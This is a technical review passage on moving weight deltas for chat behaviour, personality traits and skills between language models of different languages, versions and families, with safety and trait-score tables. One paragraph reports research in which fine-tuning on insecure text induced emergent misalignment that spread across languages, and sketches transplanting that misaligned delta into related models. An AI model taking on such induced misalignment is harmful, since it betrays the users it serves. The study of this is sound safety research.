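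A separate safety test used 200 Chinese prompts in each of seven categories, and GPT-3.5 judged the answers. In the fine-tuned Traditional Chinese model, the chat delta cut unsafe answers from 66.0% to 7.5% for prompts about insults, from 37.5% to 2.5% for crime, and from 24.0% to 4.0% for unfairness and discrimination. It made no real difference for physical harm, where few answers were unsafe without the delta.

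### Answers in the wrong language

The chat delta sometimes made Chinese models answer in English. The effect was worst in Chinese-LLaMA without fine-tuning, where only 65.0% of the answers to the general questions and 20.9% of the answers to the safety prompts were in Chinese. This changes what the safety results mean:

| Model | Unsafe answers about insults (%) | Safety answers in Chinese (%) |
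|---|---|---|
| Traditional Chinese, fine-tuned | 66.0 | 99.9 |
| Traditional Chinese, fine-tuned, with delta | 7.5 | 100 |
| Traditional Chinese, not fine-tuned, with delta | 13.5 | 62.6 |
| Chinese-LLaMA, not fine-tuned, with delta | 2.5 | 20.9 |
| Chinese-LLaMA, not fine-tuned, with half the delta | 47.5 | 99.9 |
| Chinese-LLaMA, fine-tuned | 5.0 | 100 |
| Chinese-LLaMA, fine-tuned, with delta | 2.0 | 48.1 |
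| Chinese-LLaMA, fine-tuned, with half the delta | 1.5 | 100 |

Chinese-LLaMA without fine-tuning appears very safe with the full delta, but its safe answers were mostly in English. With half the delta, it answered in Chinese again, and almost half of its answers about insults were unsafe. Language also confounds the general scores, which fell from 7.07 to 4.61 as the answers went from partly English to entirely Chinese.

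The fine-tuned Traditional Chinese model gives much cleaner evidence because it answered in Chinese with and without the delta. Adding the delta cut its unsafe answers about insults from 66.0% to 7.5%, so a delta from a mainly English chat model can change value-related behavior in Chinese, even after continual pretraining. Models without fine-tuning can also answer in the target language after the delta is added. When Huang and colleagues added the chat delta to a Korean Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, it answered all the general questions in Korean and scored 6.08, compared with 4.15 for a Korean model fine-tuned in the ordinary way.

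Like the chat delta, a personality delta could have the side effect of making a model reply in English. Meta's chat training taught Llama 2 to reply in English as well as to be helpful, and the chat delta contains both behaviors. The extraversion dialogues are also in English, so anyone who adds an extraversion delta to a Korean model should count how many of its replies are in Korean before scoring them for sociability.

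Adapting a model to a new language can also change the size of some of its matrices. Developers often add tokens to the vocabulary so that the model can write the language in fewer pieces. Each new token adds a row to the embedding matrix, which turns tokens into numbers, and to the output matrix, which turns numbers back into tokens. Huang and colleagues encountered this with Breeze-7B, a Traditional Chinese model made from Mistral-7B. They left out those two matrices and added the rest of Mistral's chat delta at a coefficient of 0.5. The result scored 7.77, compared with 7.34 for Breeze's own chat version. Chat behavior evidently doesn't depend much on the delta's changes to those two matrices. The same may be true of personality, but nobody seems to have tested it.

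The chat vector results are weak evidence against the idea that continual pretraining ruins a delta's fit. But the models had only 3.1 billion tokens of further training, which is little for the field. Code Llama, whose weights had moved far from Llama 2's, had about 160 times as much. Huang and colleagues didn't measure how far their models' weights had moved, so the results don't show at what distance a delta stops working.

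### Personality deltas in Korean and Chinese models

Sun and colleagues added their English trait deltas to a Chinese descendant of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as well as to the Korean one. They used the Korean version of the BFI for the Korean model and don't describe the Chinese questionnaire. The scores with and without each delta were:

| Receiving model | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
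|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean, no delta | 4.46 | 4.00 | 3.15 | 3.89 | 2.58 |
| Korean, high delta | 4.60 | 3.38 | 4.44 | 4.33 | 3.13 |
| Korean, low delta | 3.10 | 2.38 | 3.00 | 2.56 | 2.25 |
| Chinese, no delta | 3.32 | 3.20 | 2.25 | 3.11 | 1.43 |
| Chinese, high delta | 4.90 | 4.67 | 3.75 | 4.22 | 4.00 |
| Chinese, low delta | 3.20 | 2.11 | 2.13 | 2.22 | 2.00 |

Eighteen of the twenty deltas moved the score in the intended direction. The high-conscientiousness delta made the Korean model less conscientious, and the low-neuroticism delta made the Chinese model more neurotic. Sun and colleagues write that the deltas worked in the intended direction and don't discuss the two exceptions.

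Retention was not reported, but it can be calculated by dividing each descendant's change in score by the source model's. The high-extraversion delta raised the score by 1.29 points in Korean and 1.50 in Chinese, compared with 1.68 in the source, so retention was 0.77 and 0.89. The low-extraversion delta lowered it by only 0.15 points in Korean and 0.12 in Chinese, compared with 0.85 in the source, so retention was 0.18 and 0.14. All four retention figures are probably too high, because the Korean and Chinese models received the larger dose of 1.4.

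Across all five traits, the high deltas had more effect than the low deltas in the Chinese model but less in the Korean model. The extraversion results alone therefore can't establish that extraversion transfers between languages and introversion does not. The high deltas moved the Chinese model by a total of 8.23 points in the intended direction, compared with 5.94 in the source model, while the low deltas moved it by only 1.65, compared with 7.94. In the Korean model, the totals were 1.80 points for the high deltas and 4.79 for the low deltas.

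The models' starting scores are part of the explanation. Before any delta, the Chinese model scored lower than the source on all five traits, so it had more room to rise and less to fall. The recipe's dilution should also pull the receiving model's scores back toward the source's, which for the Chinese model means upward. If the pull is proportional to the 40% of training removed, as in the estimate for Beethoven, dilution alone would raise the Chinese model's neuroticism from 1.43 to about 1.89. That would account for most of the rise to the final score of 2.00 and would mean the low-neuroticism delta had almost no effect.

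The same correction puts extraversion at 3.01 for the diluted Korean model and 2.47 for the diluted Chinese one. Retention of the high delta becomes 0.85 in Korean and 0.76 in Chinese, which reverses their order. Retention of the low delta becomes 0.01 in Korean and 0.40 in Chinese. The Korean model still loses conscientiousness after the correction, since dilution should have lowered its score only to 3.86, not 3.38. This loss may be noise. Sun and colleagues ran every experiment five times but don't report the spread of these scores.

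### The gap between high and low

A better measure avoids the diluted baseline altogether. The high and low versions of the Korean model contain the same diluted Korean training, so the difference between their scores doesn't depend on what dilution did by itself. Dividing this difference by the one in the source gives

$$R_{\text{gap}} = \frac{s(\theta + 0.6d + 1.4\phi_{\text{high}}) - s(\theta + 0.6d + 1.4\phi_{\text{low}})}{s(\theta + \phi_{\text{high}}) - s(\theta + \phi_{\text{low}})}$$

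where $d$ is the change that language training made to the source weights.

| | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in source | 2.94 | 2.87 | 2.53 | 3.36 | 2.18 |
| Gap in Korean model | 1.50 | 1.00 | 1.44 | 1.77 | 0.88 |
| Gap in Chinese model | 1.70 | 2.56 | 1.62 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Korean gap / source gap | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
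| Chinese gap / source gap | 0.58 | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.92 |

The high version outscored the low version in all ten comparisons, so the two odd results don't mean a delta worked backwards. The ratios are much steadier than the separate figures for high and low deltas. Across all five traits, the Korean model kept 47% of the source's gap and the Chinese model kept 71%.

These figures still overstate how much the receiving models kept, because those models were tested at a higher coefficient than the source. At the same coefficient of 1.4, the source's own gaps would be wider, though none could exceed 4 points on a scale from 1 to 5. If they all reached 4, the Korean figure would drop to 33% and the Chinese to 49%. At equal coefficients, the Korean model probably kept between a third and a half of the effect, and the Chinese model between a half and 70%. Both results are for models with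 the language training applied at 0.6 strength, and nobody has published scores for either model at full strength.

The deltas slightly reduced the Korean model's ability to follow instructions, which Sun and colleagues tested on a Korean translation of the AlpacaEval benchmark. As in the vision model, the loss hardly varied with the size of the delta, so the cause may again be the diluted language training.

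### How heavily developers had adapted the two models

*Llama3.1-8B-Chinese-Chat* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes fine-tuning all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on over 100,000 preference pairs, each with a better and a worse reply. The training used ORPO, a method that teaches a model to write the better reply and avoid the worse one in a single stage. Three passes through the data in batches of 128 come to about 2,300 small updates to the weights.

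Training one of the extraversion models took about 470 updates with a batch size of 64 and a learning rate of 5e-6, compared with 3e-6 for the Chinese model. The Chinese adaptation was therefore probably at most a few times as large as the trait training, and much smaller than continual pretraining. The source model also already knew some Chinese.

The Korean model's training is less well documented. One of its datasets is named for a million question-and-answer pairs, and another appears to contain human preferences, but the developer, sh2orc, does not state how much of this data it used. If sh2orc used all million pairs, the Korean model moved further from the original model than the Chinese one did, which could explain why it kept less of the traits. The difference could also arise because Korean text is scarcer than Chinese text in most training data, or because the two tests used questionnaires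 of different quality.

Neither model shows whether a trait delta survives continual pretraining. Testing this would require a Llama-3.1-8B further pretrained on many billions of tokens of Korean. A trait delta learned on the English chat model could then be added to it with and without the chat delta, since the model would need some way to answer interview questions.

### Traits or English wording

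Sun and colleagues conclude from the Korean and Chinese results that their deltas encode "underlying personality traits rather than language-specific lexical expressions". The results do rule out the simplest alternative, that the deltas only make English words such as "party" and "awesome" more likely, because that could not make a Korean reply sound outgoing.

This argument depends on the replies being in Korean, and Sun and colleagues don't report whether they were. Diluting the Korean training and enlarging a delta derived from English-only dialogues could well produce some English answers. GPT-4o would score an outgoing reply just as highly in English.

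Even if the replies are wholly in Korean, the delta may have transferred more than English wording but less than a personality. Many multilingual models process different languages partly through the same internal features, although researchers disagree about how. According to *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025), some studies found that models handle other languages through representations biased toward English, and others found grammatical structure that languages share. In either case, a delta could strengthen a feature for cheerful tone, or for agreeing with flattering questions, and the effect would appear in Korean too.

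A useful comparison would be to translate the extraversion dialogues into Korean, train the source model on them, and add the resulting delta to the Korean model, scaled to the same length as the English delta. If the English delta did nearly as well as the Korean one, the language of the training data would matter little. If the Korean delta did much better, a good part of the English delta would be specific to English.

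The Korean test also changes two things at once. The receiving model has different weights from the source, and the questions are in a different language. Let $\Delta$ be the gap in extraversion between the high and low versions of a model. Then

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{Korean model, in Korean}}}{\Delta_{\text{source, in English}}} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{source, in Korean}}}{\Delta_{\text{source, in English}}} \times \frac{\Delta_{\text{Korean model, in Korean}}}{\Delta_{\text{source, in Korean}}}$$

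The left side is 0.57. The first factor on the right measures the loss from asking the same model in Korean, and only the second measures how well the delta fits the new weights. Sun and colleagues did not interview the source model in Korean, so neither factor is known. If the source model's gap in Korean were 1.5 points, the factors would be 0.59 and 0.96, and nearly all the loss would come from the switch to Korean. With a gap of 2.4 points, they would be 0.95 and 0.60, and the new weights would account for nearly all the loss.

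Huang and colleagues did vary both, in a smaller experiment with models of 7 billion weights. GPT-4's scores were:

| Model | Asked in English | Asked in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-chat | 7.91 | 5.23 |
| Llama 2 with Chinese pretraining and chat delta | 7.04 | 6.58 |
| Llama 2 with Chinese pretraining and fine-tuning | 1.64 | 6.33 |

The chat model scored 2.68 points lower in Chinese than in English, while the adapted model with the delta scored only 0.46 points lower. The Chinese pretraining more than made up for any effect the delta lost in the new weights, at least on Chinese questions. A personality delta might similarly look stronger in a Korean descendant than in the source when both answer in Korean, simply because the descendant writes better Korean. But retention can't be calculated from the table, because it has no scores for the pretrained models without chat training.

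### One multilingual model in 31 languages

In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) looked for the assistant persona in the activations of Qwen3-32B, a multilingual model from Alibaba, in 31 languages. They kept the weights fixed, so the study addresses the loss from changing the language alone.

For each language, Yoo and colleagues asked the model 50 translated questions, both as the default assistant and while it played 30 roles, such as a doctor or an alien. A second model picked out the answers that were fully in character. They averaged the activations within each role, then across roles, and subtracted the result from the default assistant's average. The cosine similarity between this persona direction and the English one measures how closely the two languages agree. Across the 30 other languages, similarity ranged from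 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish. It had a correlation of 0.774 with the amount of text available in the language, which they estimated from the language's share of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages.

| Languages | Mean similarity to English |
|---|---|
| 11 with much web text (such as Spanish, German, Chinese) | 0.846 |
| 10 in the middle (such as Korean, Arabic, Thai) | 0.777 |
| 9 with little web text (such as Tamil, Urdu, Swahili) | 0.577 |

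Noise explains little of the low similarity, 0.378, that Yoo and colleagues found between the English and Swahili directions. Two separate runs in English gave directions with a similarity of 0.969, and two runs in Swahili gave 0.886. If the two languages shared one direction, noise of that size would still leave a similarity of about 0.93 (the square root of 0.969 × 0.886). Yoo and colleagues found the same trend using Anthropic's method for persona vectors, but with higher similarities of 0.918, 0.860 and 0.713 for the three groups. The ranking of languages is therefore more trustworthy than any single value.

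Chinese doesn't fit the trend. It has a great deal of web text, but its similarity to English was only 0.621, the lowest in the top group, and its average similarity to the other languages was lower still, at 0.509. Its direction was also the longest of all 31, so the default assistant and the role-playing characters lie furthest apart in Chinese. Yoo and colleagues suggest that the Chinese assistant may include something the English one lacks, perhaps stronger rule-following, but they couldn't check this without access to the training data.

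These results make it plausible that an English trait delta would weaken in other languages. If a delta pushed activations along the English direction regardless of the prompt's language, 91% of the push would lie along the Spanish direction and only 38% along the Swahili one. This is a simplification, because a delta's push depends on the activations it acts on, which differ between languages. Extraversion may also be represented either more or less uniformly across languages than the assistant persona.

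These similarity figures don't help explain why the Chinese descendant kept more of the Big Five traits than the Korean one. Korean belongs to a group whose average similarity is 0.777, well above the figure for Chinese, so the Korean descendant would be expected to keep more. But the Chinese exception may be specific to Qwen, which comes from a Chinese company. The correlation with web text was only 0.482 in a check on Llama 3.3 70B, a closer relative of the source checkpoint, and 0.834 in Google's Gemma 2 27B.

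Studies of refusal also disagree. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found that prompts in the languages it tested were only weakly connected to the activation pattern for safety in English. Awkward translation is unlikely to be the cause, because literal translations and culturally adapted versions of the same prompts were closely aligned within each language. Yoo and colleagues, however, cite earlier work in which refusal directions were roughly parallel across 14 languages. The choice of languages may explain some of the disagreement, since the first study concentrated on ones with little training data.

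The direction of transfer may also matter. According to Yoo and colleagues' summary, Kim and Kang (2026) found that persona directions for evil transfer better from languages with much training data to those with little than the other way round. This suggests that English is a good language in which to learn a trait, and that a delta learned from Korean dialogues might do worse in an English model than one learned from English dialogues would in a Korean model. But Kim and Kang studied activations, and nobody seems to have tested transfer both ways with weight deltas.

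### Training in one language and testing in others

A direction can differ between languages without the behavior differing much, so it helps to train a model on a behavior in one language and test it in others. Malíčková (2026) did this in *Behavioral Reprogramming of Open-Weights Models* with a "Socratic" persona, which answers excuses and complaints with short, probing questions. The trained model replied to "I am very tired" with "From what?"

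Malíčková trained LoRA adapters on 1,458 conversations and then used DPO on 440 pairs of better and worse replies, with Slovak as the source language. The test used ten scenarios in each of seven languages and measured each reply's length and whether it ended in a question.

| Language | Replies ending in a question | Average length (words) |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 60% | 4.1 |
| English | 30% | 4.8 |
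| French | 20% | 5.3 |
| Italian | 10% | 5.1 |
| Slovak (source) | 0% | 3.2 |
| German | 0% | 5.6 |
| Portuguese | 0% | 5.8 |

Brevity carried over to every language. The original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged more than 18 words on this kind of prompt, and the trained model stayed under six. Questioning did not carry over reliably, which Malíčková attributes to differences in grammar and tokenization between languages.

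That explanation fits the table badly. Portuguese and Spanish are very similar, yet one got no questions and the other got the most. More importantly, the rate was also zero in Slovak, the language of training, so this test showed no questioning habit that could have weakened in other languages. Ten scenarios per language are also too few to rank the languages, since a model that asks a question a quarter of the time would ask none in ten tries about 6% of the time. In a second test, which counted a question at any point in a longer exchange, the rate rose to almost 48% in German but only 6.9% in Slovak.

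The result for brevity is firmer, but the data may partly explain it. Malíčková describes the fine-tuning conversations as Slovak in one place and multilingual in another. If they were multilingual, short replies in German or French would not be surprising. Brevity is also easy to share between languages because a model can stop early in any language, even one it handles poorly, whereas a good question has to suit what the person said. A personality trait is probably more like questioning than brevity in this respect.

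Harmful behavior can spread between languages too. *Cross-Lingual Emergent Misalignment* (ICML 2026) fine-tuned a 3.35-billion-parameter model from the multilingual Tiny Aya family (Salamanca, Abagyan et al., *Tiny Aya*, 2026) on insecure English text, then tested it in English, Portuguese, Turkish, Hindi, Marathi, Urdu, Hausa and Yoruba.

Misalignment appeared in all the languages, but unevenly. The model seems to have a shared misalignment direction, and the effect was strongest in languages whose internal representations overlapped most with it. This agrees with the disposition view, in which English training strengthens something that several languages share, and with the finding that the assistant direction is only partly shared. Someone who adds a trait delta to a multilingual model and tests it only in English could therefore miss much of what the delta does, or assume it has an effect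 in Hausa when it has almost none.

The Tiny Aya experiment ran every language on the same weights. The family also includes three regional models, and if they share a checkpoint with the global model, a descendant test would be fairly simple. The researchers could subtract the global model's original weights from those of its misaligned version, add this delta to each regional model, and ask all four models the same questions in the same languages. Comparing languages within one model would then show the effect of language, and comparing models in one language would show how well the delta fits the new weights.

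## Whether a delta can be carried to another version, size or family

Sun and colleagues added each personality delta only to descendants of the model it came from. But developers replace models often, and someone with an extraversion delta for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct might want the same trait in a later Llama, in the 70B model or in Qwen. Nobody seems to have tried this. A brief search of preprints since June 2025 found no test of a personality or value delta in a model of another size or family.

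Sun and colleagues trained new deltas on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with twice the learning rate and half the batch size they had used for Llama. When they combined five of these deltas with DaRE, the requested trait levels correlated with BFI scores at 0.61, compared with 0.65 in Llama. They write that their findings "extend across architectures", and the recipe does work in both families, but the results are not evidence that a delta from one family works in the other.

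The closest evidence is that researchers have moved deltas for chat behavior and maths between versions of a model, and deltas for image recognition between models of different shapes.

### From one version of a model to the next

Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, subtracted the weights of the pretrained Llama 3.0 8B from those of its chat version and added the difference to the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B. They also added the Llama 3.1 chat delta to the pretrained Llama 3.0. The two versions' weights have the same shape, so they could add each delta directly, with a coefficient of 1. The table shows each delta's effect in percentage points and the retention calculated from their scores.

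| Test | 3.0 delta in 3.0 | 3.0 delta in 3.1 | Retention | 3.1 delta in 3.1 | 3.1 delta in 3.0 | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 42.1 | 46.9 | 1.11 | 44.1 | 42.1 | 0.95 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 25.5 | 23.2 | 0.91 | 29.9 | 27.2 | 0.91 |
| Competition maths (MATH) | 11.5 | 10.6 | 0.92 | 31.0 | 27.4 | 0.88 |
| Graduate science (GPQA) | 9.2 | 10.7 | 1.16 | 9.4 | 3.6 | 0.38 |

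Apart from one result on science questions, the deltas kept about 90% or more of their effect. With the older delta, Llama 3.1 followed instructions slightly better than Meta's own chat version of it, scoring 83.3% against 80.5%. On competition maths it scored only 29.9%, against 50.3% for Meta's version. Little of that gap comes from the transfer. The older chat training had taught less maths, and a developer who reuses an old delta also gets the weaknesses of the training behind it.

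Adding the delta works so well here that the two Llama models are probably closely related, so this is a test of transfer within a lineage rather than between families.

The part of a delta that comes from preference training also seems to transfer, which matters for values. Tülu 3 is a chat model that the Allen Institute for AI built from Llama 3.1 8B in three stages. Lin and colleagues subtracted Llama 3.1 from the model at the end of each stage and added the result to Llama 3.0. The delta from supervised fine-tuning raised Llama 3.0's IFEval score from 34.5% to 69.1%. The delta that also included DPO raised it to 82.9%, slightly above Tülu 3's own 81.7% at that stage.

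The closest case to transferring a trait delta is adding a delta learned on one chat model to a newer chat model. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.0 8B Instruct on about 15,000 examples each in Malagasy, Sinhala and Turkish, then added each delta to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. On a translated test of general knowledge, the newer model improved from 27.6% to 32.3% in Malagasy and from 27.7% to 43.2% in Turkish. In Sinhala it fell from 33.0% to 32.3%, but it had already scored higher than the fine-tuned older model. Guessing gives 25% on this test, so only the Turkish result is well above chance.

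### When plain addition fails within one lineage

To find out when transfer works, Lin and colleagues treated five checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo 2 7B as versions. The first three come from the main stage, and the last two from a shorter second stage with more scientific and mathematical text. The team fine-tuned each checkpoint on the same 220,000 maths examples and added each delta to the other four checkpoints. The table shows the percentage of school maths problems each model solved.

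| Receiving checkpoint | No delta | Delta from 1 | Delta from 2 | Delta from 3 | Delta from 4 | Delta from 5 | Fine-tuned directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (step 300,000) | 13.2 | – | 19.0 | 14.3 | 11.8 | 11.9 | 45.1 |
| 2 (step 600,000) | 19.4 | 26.6 | – | 25.0 | 18.0 | 16.0 | 50.7 |
| 3 (step 929,000) | 24.4 | 32.0 | 39.8 | – | 22.6 | 24.0 | 60.4 |
| 4 (second stage, step 6,000) | 64.5 | 27.5 | 25.9 | 68.6 | – | 72.9 | 75.7 |
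| 5 (second stage, step 12,000) | 65.5 | 19.6 | 17.3 | 70.3 | 77.1 | – | 75.5 |

The deltas often failed to transfer even though all five checkpoints belong to one lineage. Checkpoint 4's delta kept its full effect in checkpoint 5, while checkpoint 2's delta kept about half of its effect in checkpoint 3. Checkpoint 1's delta cut checkpoint 5's score from 65.5% to 19.6%, so applying it more strongly would hardly have helped.

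Lin and colleagues conclude that transfer works best between checkpoints that are linearly mode connected, and that more capable models make better use of a transferred delta. They infer this connectivity from the pattern of scores and do not report loss-barrier measurements. The comparison is also harder to interpret because checkpoints 4 and 5 had already learned much of what the maths delta adds in the second training stage.

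Chat deltas did much better over the same distance. Lin and colleagues added the full chat delta of the finished OLMo 2 to checkpoint 3, and its IFEval score rose from 15.7% to 68.3%. That gain of 52.6 points matches the delta's gain in the finished model. The chat delta also raised checkpoint 3's score on school maths from 24.4% to 40.2%, although checkpoint 5's maths delta did not improve that score. Neither the distance from the source nor the delta's subject, then, determines how much of its effect transfers. The result is mildly encouraging for personality, which has more in common with chat behavior than with arithmetic.

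Even a chat delta needs a reasonably capable model to work on. Adding the OLMo 2 chat delta to a much earlier checkpoint, which answered knowledge questions at chance, raised the IFEval score only from 12.2% to 13.3%. Both views can explain this, since that checkpoint was far from the delta's source and also had little ability.

Persona directions seem to survive pretraining better than these maths deltas. Moskvoretskii and colleagues steered the finished OLMo-3 chat model with directions from very early checkpoints. The comparison is loose because the models and behaviors differ, but it fits the possibility that the direction of a push lasts longer than the input patterns that trigger it.

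A failed transfer can still be a useful starting point for fine-tuning. Lin and colleagues added checkpoint 1's harmful delta to checkpoint 5 and then fine-tuned the result, which reached 78.6%, compared with 75.5% for fine-tuning alone. Part of the gain may come from training on the same maths examples twice, once through the delta and once directly.

### Matching the units

If two models have the same shape but were pretrained separately, adding a delta from one to the other usually fails, so a transport method has to translate the delta first. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (Rinaldi et al.) does this with TransFusion, which looks for the reordering of the source model's units that best matches the target's, then applies it to the delta. This is the same repair as in the two-unit network, with the order worked out from the weights alone.

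Attention layers make this harder, because each head must stay whole. If units from different heads mix, the reordered model no longer computes the same function. Rinaldi and colleagues therefore pair the heads before they reorder anything inside them. They describe each head by the singular values of its weight matrices, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its input in its main directions and do not change when units move. The distance between head $i$ in the target and head $j$ in the source is

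$$D_{ij} = \sum_{m \in \{q,k,v\}} \big\|\Sigma^{B,m}_i - \Sigma^{A,m}_j\big\|$$

where $\Sigma$ lists the singular values and $q$, $k$ and $v$ are the head's query, key and value matrices. They choose the pairing with the smallest total distance. Inside each pair, they reorder the units so that the two sets of weights have the largest possible dot product, and they match the units of the other layers in much the same way. They repeat the matching until the order, $\pi$, stops changing. They also reorder the connections that carry a layer's input around it, so that the model never adds two lists of numbers in different orders. The edited target is then

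$$\theta_B + \alpha\,\pi(\tau)$$

where $\tau$ is the source delta and $\alpha$ the scaling coefficient.

TransFusion needs no data. In the CLIP models where adding the deltas directly had lowered scores by 7.62 points on satellite images and 22.00 on house numbers, adding the reordered deltas raised them by 4.95 and 3.64 points. The largest gain was on recognizing duplicate questions with CLIP's text encoder, where the score rose 6.50 points from 55.00%. Reordering mostly prevented the damage done by direct addition, and its gains were small compared with those from fine-tuning. The satellite score reached about 54%, while Rinaldi and colleagues' fine-tuned source model scored above 95%.

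Learning a separate coefficient for each layer, from ten labelled images per class, raised the gains to 10.00 points on satellite images and 10.52 on house numbers. Without the reordering, learned coefficients still left the house-number score 15.98 points below its starting value, so the reordering matters. But it pairs each unit with exactly one other, so the method can't move a delta from Llama-3.1-8B to Qwen2.5-7B or to the 70B model.

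### Keeping only the entries that agree with the new model's gradient

*Gradient-Sign Masking* takes another approach to models of the same shape. Instead of looking for matching units, Rinaldi and colleagues use a few labelled examples to decide which entries of the delta to keep. Their method, GradFix, starts from the gradient $g$ of the target model's loss. Moving a weight against its gradient lowers the loss. For each weight, they take the sign that most of the examples favor and keep the delta's entry only if it has the opposite sign to the gradient:

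$$m_i = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \operatorname{sign}(\tau_i) = \operatorname{sign}(-g_i)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_B + \alpha\,(m \odot \tau)$$

To first order, the edit changes the loss by

$$-\alpha\sum_i m_i\,|g_i|\,|\tau_i| \le 0$$

so a small enough edit can't make the target worse on the examples. This guarantee would hold for any vector filtered in the same way, including a random one. It is therefore no evidence that the delta carries the skill.

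The largest gain was on house numbers in a bigger CLIP model, where accuracy rose from 37.28% to 74.41% with five labelled images per class. Fine-tuning on the same images reached 67.11%, so most of the gain was available without the old delta. Fine-tuning on the full dataset reached 97.80%. In T5 text models with 50 examples per class, GradFix raised average accuracy on five tasks from 43.51% to 58.48%. Full fine-tuning reached 89.40%, but fine-tuning on the same examples reached only 42.33%, so the delta seems to have contributed more than it did in CLIP.

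A comparison in the GradFix paper casts doubt on how much of the old delta's direction survives. A variant called sign forcing kept the size of every entry in the delta but took all the signs from the new model's gradient. With one image per class, it averaged 64.18% on five image tasks, against 64.45% for GradFix and 54.45% for the unedited model. The old signs hardly mattered, and the gain apparently came from combining the delta's information about which weights to change, and by how much, with a direction from the new examples.

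For a trait such as extraversion, the labelled examples would be extraverted dialogues, and the loss would measure how badly the receiving model predicts them. If GradFix then made the model more outgoing, the experimenter would need to compare it with a model trained briefly on the same dialogues, because the change could come more from the dialogues than from the delta.

### Aligning both sides of each weight matrix

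BiCo, from Son, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer*, is the only one of the three methods that can change a delta's shape. It starts from how fine-tuning builds a delta. Suppose a layer multiplies its input $h$ by a weight matrix, and let $g$ now be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. Each step of ordinary gradient descent changes the matrix by $-\eta\,g h^\top$, where $\eta$ is the size of the step. After many steps the delta is

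$$\tau = -\sum_t \eta_t\, g_t h_t^\top$$

The columns of $\tau$ correspond to the layer's inputs and its rows to the layer's outputs, so a translation has to handle both. Son and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. They run the same labelled examples through the source model A and the target model B and record each layer's inputs, $X_A$ and $X_B$, and output gradients, $G_A$ and $G_B$.
2. They find the matrix $R_{\text{in}}$ that brings $X_A R_{\text{in}}$ as close as possible to $X_B$, and the matrix $R_{\text{out}}$ that does the same for the gradients. Both must preserve lengths and angles when they map into a wider model. A standard formula gives the answer without any training.
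3. They translate the delta with

$$\hat\tau_B = R_{\text{out}}^\top\,\tau_A\,R_{\text{in}}$$

and add it to the target at a coefficient of 1.

The resulting delta has the same shape as the target's matrix. If the models differ in depth, target layer $j$ receives the delta from the source layer at the same relative position. In a transfer from Llama-3.1-8B to the 70B model, each source layer's delta would go into two or three target layers.

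BiCo turns the simplest delta, $v k^\top$, into $(R_{\text{out}}^\top v)(R_{\text{in}}^\top k)^\top$, which translates both the change $v$ that the delta makes to the output and the input pattern $k$ that triggers it. Aligning both worked best in a test between CLIP models of the same shape. The target scored 62.2% before any transfer. With 100 images, aligning only the inputs gave 61.2%, aligning only the outputs gave 70.5%, and aligning both gave 79.7%.

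The table gives average accuracy on eight image tasks for several kinds of transfer, each with 100 labelled images.

| Target compared with source | Before transfer | With BiCo | Fine-tuned directly | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same shape, different pretraining data | 62.2 | 79.7 | 92.9 | 13.2 |
| Wider | 57.7 | 76.5 | 92.9 | 16.4 |
| Narrower | 62.2 | 81.4 | 92.9 | 11.5 |
| Wider and deeper | 73.0 | 83.2 | 94.7 | 11.6 |
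| Narrower and shallower | 65.7 | 79.9 | 93.6 | 13.7 |

(Son and colleagues print 70.29 as the starting average for the wider and deeper model, but the eight scores average 72.96.)

Son and colleagues got their largest average gain, 20.9 points, in the wider model with five images per class. Accuracy rose from 57.7% to 78.5%, still 14.4 points below direct fine-tuning. A single step of fine-tuning on the same images reached 67.2%. One step is a weak baseline, but the comparison suggests that much of the improvement came from the old delta.

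In transfers between models of the same shape, BiCo reached 83.0% and GradFix 71.3% with 20 images per class. THESEUS, the method in *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training*, aligns activations but not gradients and reached 71.1%. TransFusion, which uses no images, reached 63.7%.

The number and variety of examples also matter. With ten images, the narrower model's score on satellite images fell from 50.2% to 20.4%. With 100 images that all came from one class, the wider model averaged 66.0%, about ten points lower than with a random sample. Calibrating a trait delta only on dialogues about one topic, such as parties, might cause the same problem.

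The evidence for language models is thinner. Son and colleagues moved deltas from T5-3B to the smaller T5-Large and trained a simple classifier on the encoder's output. With 50 examples, average accuracy rose from 54.7% to 67.0%, compared with 86.8% for a T5-Large fine-tuned on all the data. These tests didn't require the models to write anything, whereas a BFI interview depends on long replies, where small errors in many layers could add up.

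Moving from Llama to Qwen would also be harder than moving within one family. The two split text into different tokens, so the rows of $X_A$ and $X_B$ would no longer describe the same pieces of text. BiCo stretches or shrinks one sequence to the length of the other, which lines up words only roughly. Son and colleagues say that different tokenization may require a more general method. Their derivation also assumes plain gradient descent, while their fine-tuning used an optimizer that rescales each weight's change separately. Because the maps preserve vector lengths, they can undo a reordering or a rotation but not the toy case in which one model's unit is twice as large.

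### Moving a direction instead of a delta

Carrying a persona direction between families is easier. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, a different team from the chat vector researchers, did this for Llama 2 7B, Qwen2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They gave two models the same sentences, recorded their activations $\Lambda_s$ and $\Lambda_t$, and used least squares to find a matrix that predicts one from the other:

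$$T = \arg\min_{T'}\,\|\Lambda_t - \Lambda_s T'\|$$

Multiplying a direction from the source model by $T$ gives the direction that is added to the target model's activations as it generates text.

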